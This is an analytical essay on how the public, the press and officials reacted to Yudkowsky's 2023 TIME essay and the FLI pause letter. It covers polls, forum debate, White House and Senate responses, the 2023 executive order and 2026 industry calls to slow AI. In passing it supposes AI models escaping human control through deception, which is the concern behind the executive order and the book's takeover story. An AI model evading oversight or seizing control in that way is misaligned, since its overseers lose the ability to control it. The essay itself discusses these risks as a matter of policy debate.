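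But people mocked the letter too, including some who knew the subject well. Narayanan called its questions about nonhuman minds and the loss of control "nonsense" and "ridiculous". Vice described the affair as "a huge mess", and the list of signatures was also a source of jokes. On CNN, Camerota admitted that people giggled at the subject because it sounded like science fiction.

Some readers took the essay seriously, including writers at Fox, DatacenterDynamics and Hot Air. The laughter at the briefing is weaker evidence of dismissal than it seems, because Doocy asked his question as a joke.

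The contrast holds better for officials and companies than for the press. I know of no reply to the essay from the White House or a major lab in those two weeks, while the letter got one from each.

 

Some people mocked the letter for a weakness that Yudkowsky had also pointed out. According to a links post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, many made fun of it because nobody had an argument for a six-month delay. thezvi was glad that FLI had published the letter, but thought the pause would do very little to slow progress and valued it mainly as practice in cooperation.

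## Whether the essay helped or hurt the case for a pause

People who already wanted to slow AI down started arguing about the essay almost as soon as TIME published it. Some thought Yudkowsky had made every moderate proposal harder to defend. Others thought a six-month pause would seem modest next to an indefinite worldwide ban. Both sides were guessing how the public would react, and polls over the next few weeks did little to settle the question.

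### The argument among allies

Much of the argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post called *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* that reproduced the essay's main demands. One member expected the essay to "just alienate people". They thought the plan would fail and that alignment researchers would lose credibility with sympathisers who still wanted to use AI to improve the world. They suggested speeding up alignment research instead of asking for a long ban.

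Another member shared Patel's worry that a false alarm would make the public harder to rouse later. But they still thought that worrying the public and governments was the most plausible way to slow AI down, even if it angered the companies.

The essay annoyed at least one AI developer, who objected to Yudkowsky's claim that many researchers expect catastrophe and carry on anyway. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," the developer wrote, explaining that they and their colleagues didn't believe the forecast. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that, in his experience, lots of people in the field do think AGI is likely to kill everyone and work on it regardless. A third person often talked to people at OpenAI and DeepMind who put the risk between 0.1 and 10 per cent, but did not think they had met anyone working on AGI who put it above 50. If that impression is typical, Yudkowsky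 overstated how many researchers share his view. He could have made nearly the same accusation using the lower estimates, and it would have been harder to deny.

The essay's defenders had more faith in ordinary readers. One thought that people who had tried ChatGPT would easily see the danger in something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving. Another said it would make no sense for someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky to ask only for better alignment research. Members also pointed to signs of success, including the question at the White House and the news that Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

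The briefing is the much better evidence of the two. But Doocy had not mentioned the six-month pause, so the essay brought the fear of extinction into the White House and did very little to help the case for the pause.

### How likely the disaster has to be

Some of the fiercest disagreement on the forum was about how likely disaster had to be to justify the plan. One member put the chance below 20 per cent and called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who did the same. Bensinger answered that even a 15 per cent risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war.

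Both positions can be written as one inequality. Let *a* be the amount by which the policy lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, *n* the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war, and *k* how many times worse extinction is than nuclear war. The policy is worth its risk if

*a* × *k* > *n*.

If a treaty lowers the risk of extinction from AI by five percentage points and raises the risk of nuclear war by one, it is justified even if the two disasters are equally bad. If it lowers the AI risk by only one point and raises the war risk by five, it is justified only if extinction is more than five times as bad as nuclear war. Yudkowsky expects some people to survive a nuclear war, so his *k*, the number of times worse extinction is, is large. His *a*, the reduction in AI risk, could also be large because he thinks AI disaster is close to certain.

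The member who had called the plan insane asked Bensinger how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, and how much the policy would reduce the risk from AI. Those are the right questions, and Yudkowsky gives no figure for either in the essay. He also says little about why a superhuman AI would want to kill people. Readers who thought the risk from AI was low therefore had little reason to change their minds before they reached the airstrike proposal. This probably put readers off more than his tone did.

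### Two sentences

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the reactions in a long post. He thought many readers had come away with a new appreciation of the danger, but the loudest replies mostly treated the essay as a call for violence or attacked anyone who denied that it was one. One forum member predicted that messages like the essay's would lead to terrorism, and another replied that such worries shouldn't stop people from discussing public policy.

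Mowshowitz shared most of Yudkowsky's concerns, though with less confidence, and wanted global limits on the size of training runs. He would have kept the essay's request for an international ban but left out the two most quoted sentences, presumably the ones about the airstrike and the risk of a nuclear exchange. He admitted that this would have made the essay less stark. He did not say that Yudkowsky had chosen wrongly, because boldness had got the essay to the White House, and it is hard to know in advance which bold statements will win attention and which will only help opponents.

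One of his readers doubted that cutting the airstrike passage would have helped. The reader argued that without it, critics would have asked why anyone should pass a law that nobody could enforce, and somebody else would have had to bring up force. The reader has a point, since Andrew Ng had objected that nobody could realistically carry out the letter's pause without government enforcement.

Mowshowitz was more critical of what Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter after the essay. Yudkowsky felt obliged to answer hypothetical questions there about what his beliefs would justify, including some that people had designed to make him look bad. Mowshowitz thought at least two of the answers were both wrong and unwise. Some of the harm that people blamed on the essay may therefore have come from these later arguments.

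Opponents used Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal against the open letter. In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), Pessimists Archive compared him to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in 1968 wrongly predicted mass famine. It quoted Yudkowsky's demands to track GPUs and destroy rogue data centres, and complained that an "agonizing number" of sensible people took him seriously enough to sign the letter. It also linked Ehrlich's ideas to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Someone who had signed only for a six-month pause might fairly have resented being associated with Yudkowsky and Ehrlich.

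But Pessimists Archive had a separate objection to the letter, that slowing AI would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. The American Enterprise Institute's writer, who had also seized on the airstrikes, was probably no easier to persuade. These articles show that the essay gave opponents a better line of attack, but not that it turned anyone against a pause.

There is a little evidence that the essay hurt the case for a pause among people closer to Yudkowsky. One commenter who had once thought him a genius wrote that they began to worry about his judgement with the TIME essay, because he was overconfident and some of his statements were misleading. A reader of the Pessimists Archive article said they had learned a lot about Nina's tooth but not much about why AI would kill everyone, and took the essay as "emotional manipulation".

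### Four friends

To test whether the essay helped or hurt the case for a pause, one forum member sent it to four friends who did not work on AI, belong to the effective altruism movement or live near San Francisco. The member then summarised what each friend said.

The first friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but knew that experts took the possibility seriously, and wanted to slow development drastically. The second thought the danger was intuitive but found the essay overwrought and its argument incomplete, and compared it to Descartes' attempt to prove by logic alone that God exists. The third knew so little about the subject that disagreeing felt like being an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist, and thought people should obviously slow down. The fourth still expected AI to improve the world, found the tone a little over the top, and wanted more safeguards.

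All four friends wanted more caution, but none is reported to have asked for an indefinite worldwide ban, and none of the summaries mentions the airstrike. After reading a demand for a shutdown, they ended up fairly close to the letter's position, which is roughly what the essay's defenders hoped for.

This anecdote covers only four people. The member chose them, called them "very smart/reasonable", and didn't report their earlier views or show anyone the letter for comparison. The four may also have been polite because they were friends, although the member thought this mattered little, having discussed AI risk with only one of them before. Another member objected to showing the essay to outsiders at all, in case it put them off effective altruism. The reply was that TIME already had 1.6 million print readers.

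### What the polls asked

On 3 April 2023, five days after the essay appeared, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. The total of 46 per cent soon appeared in arguments about the essay, including Mowshowitz's post.

In the same poll, YouGov found that 69 per cent supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" and 13 per cent opposed it. In the question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause and quoted the letter's phrase about profound risks, but did not mention Yudkowsky, extinction or a permanent ban. *New survey*, a forum post, spread the results among people worried about AI, and a commenter pointed out that the question included only one side's argument.

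YouGov had heard similar complaints about both questions and ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It asked about extinction before mentioning the pause, let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI alongside eight other threats. Again, 46 per cent were concerned, with 18 per cent very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned.

That figure is less dramatic beside the other threats on the list. Two-thirds of people were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and as many were concerned that a world war would. Pandemics and climate change also ranked above AI, while an act of God was close behind at 42 per cent and an alien invasion was at 25 per cent. People were also slightly more concerned about extinction by AI than about extinction in general (43 per cent). That makes little logical sense, because anyone who fears the first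 has reason to fear the second. Naming a cause seems to make people more worried.

YouGov also tested the wording of the pause question by randomly giving each person one of three versions. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a survey for the think tank Rethink Priorities, described the letter's signatories only as "some" technology leaders and included an opposing view.

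| Poll in April 2023 | Sample | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 | Over 1,000 leaders want a pause, and why | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About a third of 1,000 | Nothing about either side | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About a third of 1,000 | Same as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | About a third of 1,000 | Leaders' fears and critics' objections | 60% | 20% |
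| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | 2,444 | "Some" leaders' view and an opposing one | 51% | 25% |

More people supported a pause than opposed it in every version of the poll question. The exact level of support depends on the pollster, and wording seems to matter less than the commenter feared.

Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, and 72 per cent said little or not at all. Only 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. When people had to choose the likeliest cause of human extinction, 4 per cent picked AI and 42 per cent picked nuclear war. More people expected AI to do good than harm. So most of the 46 per cent who told YouGov they were concerned probably did not worry much about it in daily life.

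From these answers, Elsey and Moss concluded that Americans would be open to well-designed regulation but that "more extreme stances" might have little mass appeal. That is a reasonable guess about Yudkowsky's proposal, but they did not ask about a permanent or worldwide ban. They also warned that on such a new subject, people may make up an opinion on the spot to satisfy the pollster.

The closest test of support for a tougher policy is a poll that the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, ran with YouGov. According to AI Impacts, which collected the 2023 polls, 49 per cent supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. Rethink Priorities found almost the same figures for a pause with no mention of the law. People may not mind enforcement much when it means courts and fines, but the question did not mention that it might mean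 bombing a foreign country.

### Why the polls can't isolate the essay

All five results in the table date from after the letter and the essay, so they provide no baseline. No pollster asked whether people had read or heard of the essay.

Support for a pause, as YouGov first worded the question, fell from 69 to 61 per cent in about a week, while the argument over airstrikes was at its height. But for the second poll YouGov changed the order of the questions and surveyed only citizens, and only about 330 people saw the original wording. The letter was also no longer fresh news. Any of these could explain part of the drop.

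Comparing polls from before and after the essay doesn't reliably show its effect either. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55 per cent of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. In April, Elsey and Moss asked nearly the same question and got 70 per cent. But the share expecting more harm than good from AI was 41 per cent in Monmouth's poll and 31 per cent in Elsey and Moss's. If the news had scared people into wanting regulation, that share should have risen. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made it sound more sinister. Differences between the surveys seem to have affected the results at least as much as the essay could have.

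The essay's effect on national opinion was probably too small for polls like these to detect. Suppose that a tenth of American adults had heard of it by mid-April, which seems generous, and that it moved a net 20 in every 100 of them for or against a pause. National support would change by

0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points,

and the margin of error in YouGov's second poll was about three.

An experiment could have tested whether the essay helped or hurt support for a pause. A pollster could have shown one group the letter, a second group the letter and the essay, and a third group the letter and the essay without the two disputed sentences, then asked all three about a six-month pause. Detecting a four-point difference with reasonable reliability would have taken about 2,400 people per group. YouGov's first poll was big enough for that, but it asked only about the letter.

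Later polls show that months of publicity about AI had not made Americans much more afraid of it, and that the essay had not visibly turned them against the idea that AI was dangerous. Reuters and Ipsos found in May that 61 per cent of 4,415 adults thought AI could threaten the future of civilisation, as Reason reported, but that question is broader than one about extinction. When YouGov repeated its extinction question on 20 November with 1,989 adults, 43 per cent were concerned, down three points from April.

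### Radical flanks

One of the essay's defenders on the forum wrote that what little research evidence there was suggested that extreme actions or talk could increase support for more moderate groups. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect, although extremists can also reduce that support by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. They preregistered the climate experiment, publishing their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a favourable one afterwards. In both experiments, people supported the moderate group more when the movement also had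 a radical one, seemingly because the radicals made the moderates look less extreme by contrast.

This supports the defenders less than it appears to, because Simpson and colleagues found that the effect came from radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property, not from a radical agenda. Yudkowsky's agenda was radical, but his tactic was to write an opinion piece for a magazine. On that reading, the experiments give no reason to expect the essay made the letter more popular. Readers who took the airstrike passage as a call for violence may have seen it as a radical tactic, but nobody has tested how they would judge the letter.

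The setting is also different. A contrast can help the moderates only if the audience notices that there are two groups. Most people have heard of animal rights and climate campaigners and can tell the factions apart, but in April 2023 many Americans were hearing about the risks of AI for the first time, and some heard about the essay and the letter in the same news story. Jean-Pierre answered a question about the essay by saying she had seen the letter.

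If the essay did move the middle of the debate, it may have helped those who wanted to continue development carefully more than those who wanted a pause. Someone who wanted to stop AGI development later complained that AI companies were presenting responsible scaling policies as the sensible middle ground. Under such a policy, a company keeps training larger models as long as its safety measures keep up with the dangers it finds. According to the complaint, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used his company's policy to describe a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The pause proposed in the letter may also have looked like a milder form of the shutdown.

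### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of the letter had complained that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. That complaint applies even more to Yudkowsky's essay, which hardly mentions such harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, reports that Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories of existential risk to test whether this would distract them from current harms. Participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. So worrying about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another.

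The finding is fairly good evidence against one criticism of the essay, at least as it applies to individual readers. It doesn't cover what editors put on the front page or which experts a government invites, and according to the review, other researchers still think influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. It also doesn't settle whether the essay helped or hurt the case for a pause, because someone can become more concerned about catastrophe and still think a pause is a bad remedy.

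### The same argument in 2025

Yudkowsky did not soften his message. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title includes the condition "if anyone builds it", which headline writers had dropped in 2023, but omits the essay's "most likely". The book describes the essay's plan in more detail. Leading countries would sign a treaty, inspectors would check large collections of GPUs, and private individuals would need a licence to own more than a few. Governments would also ban research into more efficient training methods, which the essay had not asked for. Military strikes on a rogue state's data centres are still the last resort, even if that state threatens nuclear war.

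One blogger who reviewed the book puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent and prefers gradual measures. He had earlier asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than newer and better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He thought that gradualists and MIRI both sincerely believed their own positions, and that each also happened to think its message was better publicity. Gradualists want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and officials. MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and would respond to a plain warning.

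His main complaint, which Mowshowitz had made two years before, was that the book drew too much attention to the part about bombing, which critics loved to exaggerate. He would have said only that the plan followed standard arms-control practice. He wanted more about how to persuade countries to sign the treaty, since he never doubted that they could enforce one once they agreed. He also thought the book's story of an AI takeover had so many twists that readers would keep finding reasons to call it crazy.

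But he had learned to be careful about telling Yudkowsky how to reach people. Years earlier he had gently suggested that writing a Harry Potter novel was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, but he still met young researchers who had come to the subject through that novel. He also thought the public was readier than before, and wrote that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI were against it. Most of them had other reasons, such as jobs, cheating in schools or the water that data centres use. A blunt book might turn some of that hostility into support for a ban, though people who dislike AI because it helps students cheat have no obvious reason to support a treaty with China.

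In 2023 a forum member predicted that Yudkowsky's reputation would matter less and less to everyone else, because so many prominent people were now warning about AI that the public could no longer lump them together. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) showed in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics still could. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and were replying to people who said their work would destroy the world. They wrote that the AI safety community had no single text or standard argument to answer but did have "a central figure", so they answered Yudkowsky's book. This was convenient for them, because someone who asked only for audits or a six-month delay would have been harder to accuse of telling stories of doom.

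## What government did next

In the seven months after the briefing, Biden discussed AI with his science advisers, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman under oath, and Biden signed an executive order on AI. These events followed the letter and the essay, but neither text necessarily caused them. Millions of people had been using ChatGPT since November 2022, and officials already had their own AI projects.

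### Congress and the president in the first week

Two senators spoke to Fox News for its story on the briefing. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and a leader of the Senate AI Caucus, wanted the same standards of ethics and privacy for AI as for anything else. He spoke on Wednesday 29 March, and TIME published the essay online only that evening, so he was almost certainly not responding to it. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the homeland security committee, had recently held a hearing on the pros and cons of AI and planned a series of hearings. Fox quoted neither senator on the pause.

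On 4 April, five days after the briefing, Biden met his science advisers. In his public *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), he said AI could help with disease and climate change but might endanger society, the economy and national security. He cited the Blueprint and said companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them. He also blamed social media for harming young people's mental health and repeated his request that Congress pass a privacy law. He mentioned neither the letter nor the essay.

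As Biden finished, a reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be." The next question was about Trump's indictment. Biden's answer on AI was more direct than anything Jean-Pierre had said, though it fits almost any view of the risk.

The discussion itself was private, according to *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023). The advisers are scientists who follow the news, so someone may well have brought up the letter after the reporters left.

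### The chief executives at the White House

On the evening of 3 May, the White House briefed reporters by phone before the meeting with the chief executives. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an unnamed senior official said the administration had been leading on AI since "long before these newest generative AI products". Eleven reporters asked questions on topics including European law, international standards, federal workers, medical devices and copyright, but none asked about the letter, a pause or extinction.

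One reporter asked about ways AI might "go haywire", such as hacking and disinformation. The official listed risks to safety and security, civil rights, privacy, trust in democracy, and jobs. Earlier in the call, the official had said that dealing with the harms of existing systems would provide a basis for responding to much more powerful ones. Yudkowsky would reject that because he thinks methods that work on a weak system will fail on one smarter than its makers.

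Harris led the meeting the next day, and Biden dropped in. According to the White House (2023) readout, the guests were Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also attended. They discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, and how to test those systems and protect them from attackers. Harris said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*. Jean-Pierre told reporters that Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT and knows how it works".

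FLI had asked these companies to stop training larger models. The administration asked them to make sure models were safe before release, which left them free to train any model they wanted.

The new measures were modest. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) announced:

- $140 million for seven new research institutes, on top of the existing eighteen
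- a public test of several companies' models at DEF CON, a hacker convention, that August
- draft rules, due in the summer, for the government's own use of AI

The public test came closest to what the letter asked for, since FLI had wanted outside experts to check the labs' work. But it covered models that already existed, and seven companies had volunteered for it.

Much of the rest predated the letter. The administration had published the Blueprint in October 2022 and a framework for managing AI risks in early 2023. In February, Biden had ordered federal agencies to root out bias in the technology they used. Research institutes take a long time to plan, so the money for them was probably in the works before the letter called for a six-month pause. One step came later, in the last week of April, when four enforcement agencies promised to use their existing powers against harm from AI.

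None of the three White House documents mentions the letter or the essay. That is weak evidence that neither had any influence, because officials rarely credit a petition or a magazine article for their decisions. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that the letter influenced the May meeting. Suppose also that officials would have mentioned it 20 per cent of the time if it had, and never if it hadn't. Their silence should then lower your estimate only to

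(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26.

The official's claim that the administration had been leading all along also doesn't settle whether public pressure played a part. Fox had just described the White House as on the sidelines, so the official had a good reason to say this either way.

The essay's influence is even harder to find. TIME had good reason to highlight its own article's effects when it profiled Yudkowsky later that year, but the only official attention the profile mentioned was the question at the briefing.

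### The Senate hearing

Altman testified on 16 May before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*. Yudkowsky had said in March that nobody in government who seemed to understand the problem had contacted him.

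The letter has a small place in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, submitted a three-page memorandum from FLI, dated the day before. It follows a report of more than 1,200 pages from another group. CNN (2023) also described the letter in its story on the day of the hearing, as an example of calls for Altman to move more cautiously.

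Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. This was stricter than anything the White House had proposed, and would cover development as well as release. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before companies released them widely, and thought the world might eventually need an international body for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. In his opening statement, he did not repeat the call for a pause. Montgomery thought Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need to "slam the brakes on innovation".

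Blumenthal then quoted Altman's own statement to him, that developing superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is close to Yudkowsky's view, and Altman headed the company that had made GPT-4. Blumenthal went on, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and called that effect his own biggest nightmare.

It is hard to read that sentence as being about jobs. But Altman went along with Blumenthal's change of subject, talking about employment and calling GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". Marcus pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman replied that OpenAI had tried to be very clear about the size of the risks. In March, Jean-Pierre had responded to a claim about extinction by citing a document about civil rights. Blumenthal also turned a similar claim,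 from a witness he respected, into a more familiar problem.

Altman also told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post. This sounds similar to what FLI had asked for, but it covered only one company's plans, which the company could change. FLI wanted a commitment that all the main labs would share and that outsiders could verify.

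### The same podium two months later

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The 350 signatories included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Zahn (2023), *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*. The centre said it wanted to make it easier for experts to speak openly about the most severe risks.

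That afternoon, Jean-Pierre called on a reporter whom the White House transcript identifies only as Peter, probably Peter Doocy. He said a group of experts now considered AI an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic", and asked whether Biden agreed.

She didn't say. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of our time and said the country must mitigate its risks in order to seize its opportunities, repeating the opening of the 4 May fact sheet almost word for word. She then mentioned the meeting with the chief executives and said companies had to make sure their products were safe before release. In March, she had confused Yudkowsky's essay with FLI's letter, and she now attributed the new statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs", although Musk had signed only the letter. The reporter said "It's been months, Karine" as Jean-Pierre moved on.

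The next day, a reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House transcript, Kirby said the administration had taken the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office. He mentioned the meeting with the chief executives and finished, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." In March, the council had left Fox's request for comment unanswered for more than a day.

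| | 30 March | 30 May | 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in the question | Without an indefinite pause, everyone on Earth will die | AI is an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war and pandemics | AI could lead to human extinction |
| Who was making it | One unnamed expert from MIRI | "A group of experts" | "Dozen experts" |
| Request attached | Indefinite pause | None | None |
| Who answered | Jean-Pierre | Jean-Pierre | Kirby |
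| What the answer relied on | The Blueprint and a "comprehensive process" | The meeting with chief executives | The meeting with chief executives |
| Laughter after the question | Yes | No | No |

The May statement's claim was much easier to accept than Yudkowsky's. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could sign it and still think Yudkowsky was badly wrong. The statement also included no specific demands, so a government could welcome it without doing anything. Even so, neither Jean-Pierre nor Kirby said extinction was a real possibility. Kirby's "extremely seriously" is only slightly stronger than the "very seriously" Jean-Pierre had used in March.

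The people giving the warning had also changed. Altman had met the vice president less than four weeks earlier, so laughing at him would have been awkward. But reporters also asked their questions without joking, and officials could now point to a meeting. Because all of this changed at once, the transcripts can't show how much the famous signatures mattered.

Some officials sounded worried before the statement. In April, Jen Easterly, who ran the government's cybersecurity agency, called AI "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century", according to MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*. She said governments had controlled nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons of the last century, and had no incentive to use them. After the statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it on Twitter and said his government was looking at the matter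 "very carefully". On 20 June, Biden met AI experts privately in San Francisco. He told reporters beforehand that AI had "enormous promise" and risks, according to press reports that the American Presidency Project collected.

### The October executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Parts of it resemble proposals in both the letter and the essay, but it mentions neither.

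Under the order, a company that trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the government about the training run, how it protected the finished model, and how the model did in safety tests. Anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 calculations a second also had to report its location and power. Running at that speed without a break, such a cluster would reach the limit for a single model in

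10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days.

With the order, the government began to track large pools of computing power, as both FLI and Yudkowsky had wanted. The order also told officials to work on watermarks for synthetic content, another item on FLI's list. It covered models that might escape human control through deception, which was probably the closest any official American document came that year to Yudkowsky's main worry.

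But the order only required reports. A company that filed them could train a model of any size, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling that governments would lower over time. He had also considered an exemption for biology, but the order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because officials worried that people might use them to make weapons.

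The reporting rules may not have come from the letter, since FLI was one of several groups pushing in roughly the same direction. Altman had suggested a capability threshold to the Senate, and in July seven companies had voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

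By 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for a slower pace. In July, staff signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

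Of these three, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Amodei still did not call for a moratorium, but he now asked his competitors to slow down together, as FLI had.

Axios reported by 14 September that Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a strong, smart president. His answer was blunter than the White House's in 2023, when Jean-Pierre avoided saying what it thought of slowing down.

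On 29 September, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on what the White House called "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these would stop or shorten a training run.

The table sets the main requests of 2023 beside the closest thing to each that companies or governments had offered by early October 2026.

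| Request in 2023 | Who made it | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | FLI | Amodei's evaluators, and the auditor in the White House accord |
| A joint halt by the leading labs | FLI | Amodei's call for companies to coordinate their pace |
| Tracking of large computing clusters | FLI and Yudkowsky | Biden's reporting rules, which Trump revoked |
| International agreements | Yudkowsky | Amodei's call for cooperation between countries |
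| A falling limit on computing power | Yudkowsky | None known |
| An indefinite, worldwide ban, with force behind it | Yudkowsky | None known |

Insiders had come to support much of what the letter proposed, but no government is known to have adopted the shutdown that Yudkowsky asked for. Amodei's proposals resemble the letter's, but that alone doesn't show that the letter led to them. He had watched AI develop for three more years, and his company was building some of the most capable systems in the world.

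He does seem to agree with Yudkowsky that no lab can solve the problem by stopping alone. Otherwise he would not have needed to ask the others to join in.
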